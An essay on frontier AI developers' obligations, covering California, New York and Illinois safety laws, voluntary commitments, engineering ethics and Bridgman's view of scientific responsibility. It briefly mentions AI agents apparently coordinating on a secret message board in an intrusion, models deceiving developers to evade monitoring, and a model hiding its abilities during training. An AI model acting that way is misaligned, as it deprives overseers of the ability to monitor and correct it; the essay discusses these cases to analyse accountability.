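Legislators can create a role where custom has not. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Some of its duties apply to every frontier developer, according to the text reproduced in the AGORA archive. Each developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, including information such as the model's intended uses. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

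Large frontier developers, the ones above the law's revenue threshold, must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it every year. They must send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, by default every three months. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

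New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the required frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's. The deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, at 72 hours, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. It must renew the statement every two years. The regulator will publish a list of the companies that have filed (Public.Law, *N.Y. General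 Business Law Section 1428*, 2026).

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028.

These laws answer two of the questions that custom left open by specifying who occupies the role and, in California and New York, having the attorney general enforce it. New York's public list resembles a register of office-holders. On Simmons's view, however, a statute has no moral force merely because a legislature passed it, so something else has to explain why a company does wrong by breaking it. Moreau's tax example suggests an explanation. Everyone has a vague duty to take care with dangerous things and warn people about them, and the statute makes this duty specific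 by requiring a report within 72 hours. A developer that waits a week has then failed in a duty that was less definite before the law.

The laws specify much less about how safe a model must be. California requires a large developer to follow a safety framework but lets the developer write it, and fines developers that break their own. A developer that commits to strict limits therefore risks a fine that a developer with a vaguer framework does not. How safe its models must be is the most important part of the developer's role, and the developer decides it, rather than Hardimon's function or Simmons's outside principle.

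The reporting duty is also narrower than it sounds. California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or injury, and another requires harm from a risk that meets the law's definition of catastrophic. The Hugging Face intrusion could qualify only under the fourth, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it, and must demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the agents' secret message board meets these conditions.

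New York's law exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. A university that trained a model as powerful as OpenAI's for such research would be as much a maker as OpenAI is, but it would not have OpenAI's statutory duties. The legislators were evidently more concerned with large companies than with the act of making a powerful model.

### Promises to the public

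Promises avoid much of this difficulty, because even Simmons accepts that people can bind themselves, and they answer the voluntarist objection because nobody has to make them. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made commitments announced by the British and South Korean governments. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, to set thresholds above which they would consider risks intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

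Every promise is voluntary when someone makes it, so the companies' description of these commitments as voluntary does not mean, as some readers think, that the companies may drop them at will. T. M. Scanlon argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), roughly, that if I deliberately lead you to expect that I will do something, knowing that you want to be sure of it, I must do it unless you release me. This principle applies rather well to the Seoul commitments with respect to the two governments, which wanted assurance and received it. It applies less well to a farmer in Bolivia who has never heard of the commitments. She has an interest in whether the companies keep their word, but they have not led her to expect anything.

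Laura Valentini's *Respect for Persons and the Moral Force of Socially Constructed Norms* suggests a way to include more people. Valentini argues that a social norm binds us when people's own commitments support it and it does not conflict with morality, because ignoring the norm would disrespect those people. California's legislators found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice. If employees, officials and customers are committed to that practice, a company that abandons it may wrong them even if it never promised them anything individually. This still leaves out the farmer, unless her government is committed to the practice on her behalf.

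There are also limits to what a promise can require. Anthony Reeves argues that judges have no generally binding duty to be faithful to the law, even if they took office voluntarily and swore a public oath. If he is right, a company's published policy is unlikely to bind it in every circumstance either. A developer should presumably depart from its policy if following it would put more people in danger. But a developer that departs from a voluntary policy reviews its own reasons for doing so, whereas a judge who departs from the law usually has to give reasons that a higher court can review.

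#### Who can release a company from its promise

The person who received a promise can normally cancel it, but the person who made it can't, because a promise its maker could cancel at will would give no assurance. The British and South Korean governments could perhaps release the companies from what they promised in Seoul, at least as far as those promises were owed to the two governments. But nobody can release a company from a promise to humanity, because humanity has no way to make that decision collectively and the company's board can't make it on humanity's behalf.

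The same problem affects enforcement. In August 2025, *Time* reported that sixty British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without promptly publishing details of its safety testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments. As representatives of a country that had received the promise, the parliamentarians had some standing to complain, but they could not force the company to act.

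Legal charters are more enforceable. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form of company whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose, and OpenAI's business took the same form in October 2025. Both are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for failing to strike that balance, but the people the public purpose is supposed to benefit cannot.

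#### Whether a right to revise empties the promise

The main frameworks have become more conditional since the companies first published them. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 version that whether it adopted the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its models' capabilities advanced faster than its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral commitment, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while less careful ones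 continued.

The companies had said from the start that they would revise these documents. They had good reason to, since nobody in 2023 knew how to test a model for dangerous capabilities very well, and companies needed to be able to correct useless tests. But a promise can be binding even if the person who made it may revise it. A shop may raise its prices tomorrow, but it must charge you today's price today. Likewise, a developer that has published a framework must follow it until it announces a change, and must not publish one that it already intends to abandon.

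How much this matters depends on when the company uses its right. If a developer drops a threshold years before any model could reach it, people have time to object and employees have time to leave. If it drops the threshold in the week a model reaches it, the promise has failed in the situation it was made for. Anthropic's promise to pause mattered little while its models were weak, and the company withdrew it as they were becoming powerful. It did so openly and gave its reasons, which is more than promise-breakers usually do, but explaining why it no longer wanted to be bound did not release it from the promise.

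California's law does more to make large developers disclose changes to their frameworks than to hold them to their original commitments. A developer has 30 days after a change to publish it, so people may learn that it has relaxed its framework only after the relaxed version is in use. The developer must publish a justification, but the law sets no standard for how good it must be. A company can also keep the framework it publishes for legal purposes separate from its voluntary policy, as Anthropic has done, so that the fine for non-compliance applies only to the legal framework.

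Using promises to explain what makers owe has an awkward consequence. A developer that promised to pause has a duty to do so, while a developer with equally dangerous models and no published policy lacks that duty, although the second is probably more worrying. California has narrowed this difference by requiring every large developer to publish a framework, but a company can still write one that promises very little.

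## Professional duty and whether AI developers have one

A company that promises little in its safety framework owes little under it, but its employees may have duties that the company did not write and can't cancel. A hospital that wants to empty its beds, for example, can't release its doctors from their duty to treat patients properly. Whether the people who build frontier models have such duties depends largely on whether they belong to a profession.

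### What makes an occupation a profession

*Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, a textbook chapter for engineers, uses "profession" in a narrower sense than everyday speech, where any paid work can count. Members of a profession in this sense have expertise that takes long training, serve some public good such as health or justice, and regulate themselves by writing a code of ethics and disciplining those who break it. They usually also need a licence. According to the chapter, these arrangements exist because the public lacks the knowledge to judge professionals' work. Most people who cross a bridge, for example, can't tell whether it is safe, so they have to trust the engineers who designed and inspected it.

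The philosopher Michael Davis thinks some of these features are incidental. Davis (2002), in *Do the Professional Ethics of Chemists and Engineers Differ?*, defines a profession as people in one occupation who voluntarily organise to earn a living by openly serving a moral ideal. They must do so in a morally permissible way, and their standards must go beyond what law, the market and ordinary morality require. This definition doesn't require a licence, but it excludes torturers, however long they train, because there is no morally permissible way to do their work. Critics who think that building frontier models is wrong in itself would have to say the same about AI developers.

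On this definition, members of a profession choose what their code requires, and they might not include public safety. *Engineering Codes of Ethics* (Luegenbiehl and Davis, 1992) describes the code that American electrical engineers adopted in 1912, which made protecting the client's or employer's interest the engineer's first obligation. The engineer's duty to the public was mostly to help people understand engineering. AI developers could organise themselves and adopt a similar code.

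### Why a code binds people who never signed it

Many engineers have never joined a professional society or promised to follow its code. Luegenbiehl and Davis argue that the code binds them anyway because each engineer benefits when the others follow it. Suppose an employer asks an engineer to approve a cheap design that would put strangers at risk. Without a code, her refusal is a personal objection, and the employer can replace her with someone who doesn't share it. If engineers in general refuse such work, replacing her achieves nothing, so she can follow her conscience without losing her job. An engineer who relies on this protection but breaks the code himself is cheating the rest. He can't excuse himself by saying he never promised anything because, as Davis puts it in *ethics and engineering*, other engineers will answer, "You committed yourself to the code when you claimed to be an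 engineer."

Luegenbiehl and Davis accept that the argument depends on what other engineers do, because if most of them ignored the code, an engineer would have no professional reason to follow it. The argument also explains what she owes her colleagues better than what she owes the public. If her bridge collapses, the people on it have a complaint against her whether or not other engineers follow the code, because she had a general duty not to endanger them. The code's main value to the public is practical, since it makes an engineer's refusal harder to override.

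### The Challenger launch

The National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code the textbook chapter quotes, requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgment and this endangers the public, ACEC's *Professional and Ethical Conduct Guidelines* (2023), written for American consulting engineers, require the engineer to notify the client and any other appropriate authority. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computing professionals, says in its 2018 code that "the public good is always the primary consideration". If developers can't reliably predict a machine learning system's future risks, the ACM code requires them to reassess it frequently or not deploy it.

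In January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, had to apply the rule about safety at short notice. Roger Boisjoly, a specialist in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between the rockets' segments, had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failure could kill the crew. The O-rings had eroded on previous flights, and the worst erosion had followed the coldest launch. On the evening of 27 January, the temperature for the next morning was forecast to be close to freezing. Thiokol had done almost no tests below 40°F (4°C), so the engineers had to extrapolate, and they unanimously recommended against launching.

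NASA would not launch without Thiokol's approval, and its officials pressed the company to reconsider. Boisjoly and a colleague went through the evidence again for their managers but did not persuade them. One of the managers, Jerald Mason, then told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund, who had opposed the launch, changed his mind. The shuttle broke apart just over a minute after lift-off, and all seven astronauts died. Boisjoly gave documents and testimony to the presidential commission that investigated the accident. People at Thiokol shunned him, and he left the company. In 1988 the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility.

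Luegenbiehl and Davis think that Lund let his engineers down, because they had a right to expect another engineer to put safety first. For most of the evening the engineers' objection could have stopped the launch, since NASA had a practice of not launching unless the technical people approved. It no longer could once Lund, the one engineer whose approval mattered, agreed to think like a manager. The commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know how strongly the engineers opposed the launch. A duty to notify the appropriate authority is meant to ensure that decision-makers learn of such opposition, but it is hard for a junior employee to fulfill when he has already lost the argument with his own managers.

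The codes also left the meaning of "the public" unclear. Luegenbiehl and Davis ask whether the astronauts were part of it, since they worked for Thiokol's client. They reject one possible reading, that a danger counts as public only if it threatens everyone more or less equally, because few dangers do and engineers would be left with a very weak duty. Human extinction would count even on that reading. But AI developers who adopted the engineers' rule could still disagree about whether a particular model threatened extinction, and they would often have no accepted safety standard to consult, just as Lund had none for O-rings in the cold.

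### Whether AI development qualifies

By 2019, companies, governments and other bodies had issued at least 84 statements of ethical principles for AI, many of them resembling the principles of medical ethics. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that such principles would work less well in AI than in medicine, because AI development lacked four things that medicine has.

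- **A common aim.** A doctor and a patient both want the patient to get better, and the law requires the doctor to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and those in private companies have their main legal duties to shareholders.
- **A professional history.** Doctors have worked out over centuries what a good doctor does, often after terrible failures. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable tradition.
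- **Proven methods for applying principles.** Hospitals have ethics committees, review boards and settled precedents. Developers have to work out for themselves what a word such as "fairness" requires of a particular system.
- **Accountability.** A medical board can end a doctor's career. The ACM can expel a member, who can go on writing software the next day.

Some of these points apply less to frontier developers than to AI developers in general. Mittelstadt was writing about everything from criminal sentencing to medical software, whereas only a few companies train frontier models, and their staff do similar work. People disagree about what "fairness" means, but nearly everyone, including shareholders, agrees that human extinction would be bad. Developers and the public therefore share at least one aim, although they may disagree about how much risk to accept in pursuit of other aims.

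Medicine is also a demanding standard for a profession. Luegenbiehl and Davis regard engineering as a profession, even though they report that most American engineers have no licence and that engineering societies rarely enforce their codes. Some had argued that engineers do too many different things to share one code, much as Mittelstadt argues about AI developers. Luegenbiehl and Davis reply that engineers spent three-quarters of a century trying to write one, which suggests that engineers saw themselves as a single profession. Replying to Mittelstadt in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), Elizabeth Seger accepts that broad principles are a poor basis for detailed rules but thinks they can still influence the culture in which developers work.

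By Davis's definition, AI developers have some features of a profession but not yet its standards. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slowdown in developing the most advanced systems. They acted together for a public ideal, beyond what the market required. But they asked for a change in policy and did not agree on what each of them would refuse to do at work. A researcher who refuses to train a dangerous model still can't count on her colleagues to refuse as well. Many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have the job title "member of technical staff", which doesn't name a profession.

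If AI developers became a profession, their professional duties would come from belonging to it, not from having made a dangerous model. An outside evaluator or a university researcher could belong to the same profession and owe the public the same standard of care. Professional duty would therefore be a special obligation, but it would apply to all members of the profession rather than specifically to those who make dangerous models.

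#### Licences for people and rules for companies

Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems. He thought it odd that the state licenses doctors but not the people who build systems to replace a doctor's judgment. Attempts to license software engineers have had little success. The national council of American licensing boards introduced an examination for them in 2013 and withdrew it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in five sittings.

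The state laws of 2025 and 2026 more closely follow another of Mittelstadt's recommendations, to shift from the ethics of individual professionals to the ethics of organisations. California, New York and Illinois all place their main duties on companies. New York's register of large frontier developers slightly resembles a licensing scheme, but nobody has to pass an examination, and an engineer who does reckless work at one registered company can take a job at another.

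Regulating companies makes sense if, as Mittelstadt argues, employers largely determine what their staff can do. But regulation gives an employee in Boisjoly's position less support than a strong profession would. California's ban on retaliating against safety staff helps them once a disagreement is serious enough to report. A profession could also give them a shared standard to cite when a manager first asks them to change their minds.

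### Oaths, and whether they change conduct

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building an atomic bomb. When he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, he suggested a voluntary Hippocratic oath for scientists. In *A Hippocratic Oath for Scientists* (1999), he recommended a pledge written by American students. Those who take it promise to consider the ethical implications of their work before they act, and not to use their education for any purpose "intended to harm human beings or the environment".

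The second promise would stop someone from designing nerve gas, but it would not stop many AI developers, since hardly any of them intend to harm anyone. The danger they may create is a side effect of work they expect to be beneficial. The promise to consider implications applies to them, but a developer could keep it by thinking hard about the risk of extinction and then continuing the same work. An oath for AI developers would have to cover unreasonable risk as well as intended harm.

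Individual oaths also lack the protection Davis finds in a code. Rotblat left the project out of conscience, but his colleagues stayed and tested the first bomb about seven months later. If hundreds of them had taken and kept the same oath, leaving would have been easier for each and would have affected the project more.

The evidence that oaths and codes change behaviour is mixed. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Truth Telling Under Oath* (2019), Nicolas Jacquemet and colleagues found that signing an oath to tell the truth cut lying by about half when the instructions described false statements as lies, but had a weaker effect when the instructions used neutral language. These volunteers were giving up small sums of money within minutes of signing, which is much easier than giving up a career years later.

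Studies of whether codes of ethics change behaviour at work are less encouraging. Mittelstadt cites an experiment in which the ACM code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies, which found that simply having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. This supports Seger's emphasis on culture, but it is a problem for AI developers, because the handful of powerful companies that employ them would largely decide whether their code had any effect.

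### The OpenAI dismissals

The lack of an agreed code mattered in October 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information outside its established procedures, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

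The three replied in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they had acted within the mandates of their jobs and the norms of the time. They call the investigation unprecedented and say OpenAI was developing its policies for it in real time. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni, who was working on commitments between companies to keep AI models' reasoning open to human monitoring, says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He says he never shared the company's intellectual property and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

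Wang's case is different. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, its IT staff had failed to remove it when she asked, and she reported the incident within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message.

OpenAI denies punishing them for their views. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR, as reported in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to an internal memo, the company strongly agreed with the recommendations in their letter, including keeping outside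 auditors inside OpenAI. The company has not published details of the alleged violations, and METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

Each side could cite part of an engineering code. Engineers must put public safety first, but Davis (2021), in *Engineering and ethics*, notes that they also have important obligations to clients and employers, including confidentiality. The duty to go to an outside authority applies when someone has overruled an engineer on safety. Korbak and Balesni do not claim to have been in that position. They say that talking to outsiders was part of their work and that they did it properly, while OpenAI says that the three broke clear rules about information. Both sides could accept that safety researchers have a professional duty to be candid with an evaluator and still disagree about whether a particular document should have left the company.

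A profession might have provided someone other than the employer to consider that disagreement, although a code would not have settled it. The National Society of Professional Engineers, for example, has a board that answers members' questions about ethics and publishes its opinions, so an engineer can ask what she may tell an outsider. OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the researchers it says broke them, and decided the penalty. The three researchers asked the company to set out clearly how its staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would help, but OpenAI would still be writing the rules.

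## The claim that scientists are exempt

Engineering codes add to what engineers owe the public. After the Second World War, some physicists thought that people who produce knowledge owe society less than others do, at least for the consequences of that knowledge. The best-known defender of this view was Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946. His paper *Scientists and Social Responsibility* appeared in 1947, and again in 1948 in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *Time* magazine reported his opinion of physicists' guilt about the bomb, quoted in Jalloh's *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (2024): "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

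### Bridgman's case

Bridgman rejected a demanding duty. It would have required scientists to make sure society put their discoveries to good use, and it would have entitled society to punish those who failed. A chemist who discovered a useful solvent, for example, would have had to stop anyone from poisoning a river with it.

Bridgman believed that science could not survive such a duty. In a passage that Douglas quotes, he wrote that understanding nature takes all of a person's ability, so anyone who attempts it can "dare to accept no handicaps". A physicist who dropped every question that might lead to a weapon would have had to give up much of nuclear physics, including work that led to treatments for cancer.

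Bridgman also thought that society as a whole should control discoveries. In October 1945 he told a Harvard audience that responsibility for the bomb fell on the government and the people, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Prof. Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945). He wanted politicians to use their existing powers, such as funding research and regulating industry. Bronowski (1956), in *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist*, gave this argument a democratic basis, arguing that people who tell scientists they should not have invented something are asking them to make decisions that belong to the nation. Klaus Fuchs made such a decision by himself when he gave the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union, and hardly anyone admired him for it.

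Bridgman's objection about fairness was that even if scientists are better than other people at controlling what they discover, this does not give society a right to their labour. He associated the idea that it does with the Marxist slogan "From each according to his ability". Still, in a 1950 passage reproduced by Today in Science History, he wrote that scientists need a social philosophy even more than the average person does, because they understand some aspects of science's relation to society best. He wanted them to do this thinking freely, without society being able to demand it.

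The argument that nobody can foresee how people will use a discovery is clearest in J. Robert Oppenheimer's *Physics in the Contemporary World* (1948), a lecture that the *Bulletin* printed in the same issue as Bridgman's paper. Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory that built the bomb, and he says that physicists "have known sin", but he also says that no scientist can hope to evaluate what his research will eventually do for other people, except that sound research will produce knowledge. He concludes that telling scientists to take responsibility for the results is little more than telling them to feel uncomfortable, and that it may encourage them to interfere in matters they know nothing about.

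This argument holds for someone who studied the atomic nucleus in 1920 and could not have foreseen Hiroshima. But people who can't foresee every use of their work can often foresee some. Frontier AI developers name the capabilities they consider dangerous and test their models for them, so they can't claim those dangers were unforeseeable. Douglas adds that it may be easier to decide what a scientist should have foreseen than what an ordinary citizen should have foreseen, because scientists routinely discuss the implications of their work with one another.

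### What his argument leaves in place

The *Bulletin* printed Bridgman's paper with six comments, by the chemist Harold Urey, the physicists I. I. Rabi and Lee DuBridge, and three others. According to Jalloh, some of the commenters replied that scientists could consider the consequences of their work voluntarily, out of an inner compulsion, or as citizens. Bridgman did not object to scientists doing so voluntarily, so the first two suggestions don't counter his argument. The third is a stronger reply, because if every citizen has a duty to consider how his actions may affect others, a scientist who shares that duty is not being singled out for his talent.

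Bridgman himself voluntarily took political stands. In 1939 he closed his laboratory to citizens of totalitarian states, as Sopka recounts in *Percy Williams Bridgman*. In 1955 he signed the Russell–Einstein manifesto, which urged governments to keep the peace because of the hydrogen bomb.

In March 1946, when the United States was preparing to test atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll, he wrote to the physicist Hans Bethe about the possibility that the ocean would explode. He worried less about the explosion, which "would not very much affect a world of dead men", than about what might happen if the ocean did not explode but the public later learned that scientists had relied on a weak argument and taken "a stupendous chance". People might then turn against science and destroy it. Protecting science is a strange reason to avoid such a risk, but his letter implies that scientists should do everything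 in their power to rule out a catastrophe before an experiment, which is at least as much as his critics asked of them.

Bridgman's political philosophy supports a smaller exemption than his language suggests. He pictured a free society as one in which individuals have rights against interference but no claim on one another's labour unless they agree to it. This is a reason to doubt that the chemist must guard every river against his solvent, but it does not allow him to pour the solvent into a river himself. Someone who exposes his neighbours to a serious risk of death is interfering with them, and they can tell him to stop without claiming any of his labour. Bridgman's argument therefore counts against a duty to control what other people do with a discovery, but it does not release scientists from the general duty not to endanger others.

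### Douglas's reply

Douglas starts from the premise that everyone must avoid recklessness and negligence, which requires thinking about the possible effects of their actions, including unintended ones. She asks whether being a scientist cancels this duty. She argues that taking on a role usually leaves a person's other duties unchanged. A new parent, for example, acquires duties to the child but still has to drive carefully past other people's children.

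Some roles remove duties. A defence lawyer who learns from a client about a past crime does not have to report it, although Douglas thinks most other people would have to. The lawyer can keep silent because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering crimes. If there were no police or prosecutors, his silence would be much harder to defend. Douglas concludes that a role can remove a general duty only where an institution has assigned the task to someone else.

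Her next premise is that no institution has taken over the task of considering the consequences of science. Review boards do part of this for experiments on people, but they usually examine a project at one stage. Many important choices come later, when a scientist adjusts a method or decides how to classify an ambiguous result, and readers of the published paper may never learn of them. An overseer who took full responsibility would have to follow the project throughout and have the authority to change it. Scientists therefore can't hand over their responsibility without losing the freedom that Bridgman wanted to protect.

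Bridgman's defenders could reply that knowledge is valuable enough to justify an exemption even without such an institution. Douglas answers that we do not treat knowledge as more important than everything else. We forbid testing chemicals on children, for example, even though it might be the best way to learn what the chemicals do to them.

Douglas also gives an example of scientists accepting the duty. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb in 1945, physicists worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Bethe calculated that this could not happen. Douglas asks who else could have foreseen the danger and ruled it out. Her example shows why excusing scientists from thinking about consequences would be dangerous. But Bethe's calculation concerned the immediate effects of a test, and it is much harder to calculate what people will do with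 a discovery over the next fifty years.

Jalloh defends a narrower version of Bridgman's view. People who commit themselves to science adopt understanding as their aim, and within science only reasons connected with that aim count. In chess, likewise, wanting to teach your opponent may be a good reason to make a weak move, but it is not a reason that belongs to the game. This is plausible as an account of what scientists should believe. Wanting the atmosphere to be safe would not have been a proper reason for Bethe to conclude that it was. But an experiment is also an action that affects the world. If the building catches fire during a chess game, the players should leave, even though the rules give them no reason to. Jalloh accepts that responsibility for consequences exists but places it outside science proper, so a scientist can still have it as a human being.

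Douglas's argument shows that scientists have the same general duties as everyone else, but it doesn't show that makers owe more than other people. The extra duties she assigns to scientists, such as reporting data honestly, reviewing colleagues' papers and training students, exist mainly to help science produce reliable knowledge, so a researcher could meet all of them while building something that ought not to exist.

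### If a regulator took over

If exemption requires giving up autonomy, some makers might accept that. Douglas thought it too great a loss for science, and it would certainly have been too great a loss for Bridgman. The National Academy of Sciences' *Percy Williams Bridgman* (2024) says he preferred to work alone in his own laboratory and machine shop and rarely shared the authorship of a paper. Companies that make drugs or run nuclear power stations are used to inspectors and licences. Frontier developers resemble these companies more than they resemble Bridgman, so in giving up some autonomy they would lose less of what made it worth protecting.

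Suppose a government agency had to approve every training run of a frontier model, could see whatever the developer's staff could see, and could stop the run at any time. The agency would answer to elected politicians and would decide whether the benefits justified the risk. Douglas would welcome the political oversight, since she argues in *The Rightful Place of Science* (Douglas 2021) that decisions binding on a whole society must remain democratically accountable. A developer that proceeded with the agency's approval could fairly say that weighing the benefits against the risk had not been its job. If the agency had misjudged the balance, it would bear much of the blame.

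The developer would still have some obligations, because its position would differ from the defence lawyer's. Detectives can investigate a crime without the lawyer's help, so his silence need not prevent justice, but the agency would depend on the people who trained the model to explain what they had seen and what worried them. Those people would also have to act on new information. An engineer who noticed halfway through an approved run that the model was hiding its abilities could not carry on just because the permit was still valid. Similarly, a review board's approval of a drug trial does not allow a doctor to keep giving the drug to patients who collapse after the second dose.

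The release from responsibility would also depend on how good the agency was. A company that had lobbied to keep its regulator short of staff could hardly use the regulator's approval as an excuse. California currently lets large developers write their own safety frameworks, so they still make most of the decisions about how much risk is acceptable and, by Douglas's reasoning, remain responsible for those decisions.

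### Discovering a fact and building a machine

Bridgman's remark about God makes more sense for discoveries than for inventions. Uranium atoms could split long before chemists in Berlin found evidence of fission in 1938, but a bomb exists only because people built it. Someone could therefore accept Bridgman's exemption for discoverers but not for builders.

Bridgman's war work shows how hard it can be to separate the two. From late 1943 he measured how forms of uranium, and later plutonium, behaved under very high pressure. He was discovering facts about nature, much as he did in peacetime, but for Oppenheimer's bomb project. According to Jalloh, this kind of work contributed directly to the design of bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. If discoverers are exempt whatever they know about the purpose of their work, a weapons programme could exempt much of its staff by assigning each of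 them a measurement. It seems more reasonable to ask what Bridgman knew about the intended use when he handed over his results.

The philosopher David Koepsell does not think pure researchers are exempt either. In *On Genies and Bottles* (2010), he criticises the old maxim that only technologists and politicians are to blame for harmful uses of science. He argues that scientists should reconsider their share of the blame where research could lead to catastrophe. Medical researchers already have to protect the people they experiment on, and Koepsell would extend this concern to all of humanity.

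One of Koepsell's examples is an Australian experiment on mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice. Researchers trying to make mice infertile added a gene to the virus and found that the altered virus killed even some vaccinated mice. They published the result in 2001, and critics feared that it would help someone make a deadlier smallpox. It would be harsh to blame the researchers for a result that surprised them, but they knew about the danger when they chose to publish. Koepsell's argument is therefore stronger against publishing the result than against doing the experiment. It also leaves most of the blame for any attack with the attacker, since shared blame need not be equal.

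Training a frontier model is a form of construction. Developers often discover what a model can do only after they have trained it, but they are learning about something they made, as a car manufacturer does from a crash test. A mathematician who publishes a proof about why certain training methods work has a better claim to Bridgman's exemption. An employee who finds a way to train her company's next model with a tenth of the computing power is closer to Bridgman in 1943, because she has discovered a fact and knows what her employer will build with it.

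## Causing harm, enabling it and owing repair

Bridgman measured how plutonium behaved under pressure, other people designed the bomb, and an aircrew dropped it on Nagasaki. All of them contributed to the deaths there, though in very different ways. Courts often have to decide how far back responsibility goes in a chain of acts like this. They usually ask first whether a person's act contributed to the harm, and then whether it did so in a way that should make the person answer for it.

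### Two fires and three factories

The usual "but for" test works well in simple cases. If a farmer's fire spreads to his neighbour's barn and destroys it, the farmer caused the destruction, because the barn would still be standing without the fire.

Suppose two farmers who have never met each light a fire, and the fires merge and destroy a barn that either fire alone would have destroyed. The but-for test clears both farmers, as it would clear a drunken captain whose ship would have sunk in a storm anyway. But courts hold both farmers liable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*.

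For AI, Porter and colleagues use a test that gives a better answer in such cases. It counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions. Imagine that 10 kilograms of a poison will kill the fish in a river, and three factories, A, B and C, each release 5 kilograms. If any one factory had released nothing, the other two would still have killed the fish, so under the but-for test none of them is a cause. But A and B together released enough to kill the fish, and B's release alone would not have been enough. A is therefore a necessary part of a sufficient set, which makes it a cause. The same reasoning applies to B and C.

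Causation also depends on timing. If the second farmer's fire arrives an hour after the first has destroyed the barn, only the first fire is a cause, because no barn is left for the second to burn. Likewise, a company whose model does harm can't deny causing it because a rival would have built a similar model a month later, though the company may still argue that the rival's plans made its decision to build the model permissible.

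Both tests count too many things as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity were probably necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada. By the same standard, everyone whose writing a company used to train a model may have helped cause what the model does.

### When someone else acts in between

Hart and Tony Honoré proposed a way to shorten the list in a 1959 book, also called *Causation in the Law*. *Causation Outside the Law* (Lipton 1992) discusses one of their examples. A man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. Just as the flames are about to go out, a second man, acting on his own, pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré held that the second man caused the forest fire and the first did not, even if the first had wanted it to happen.

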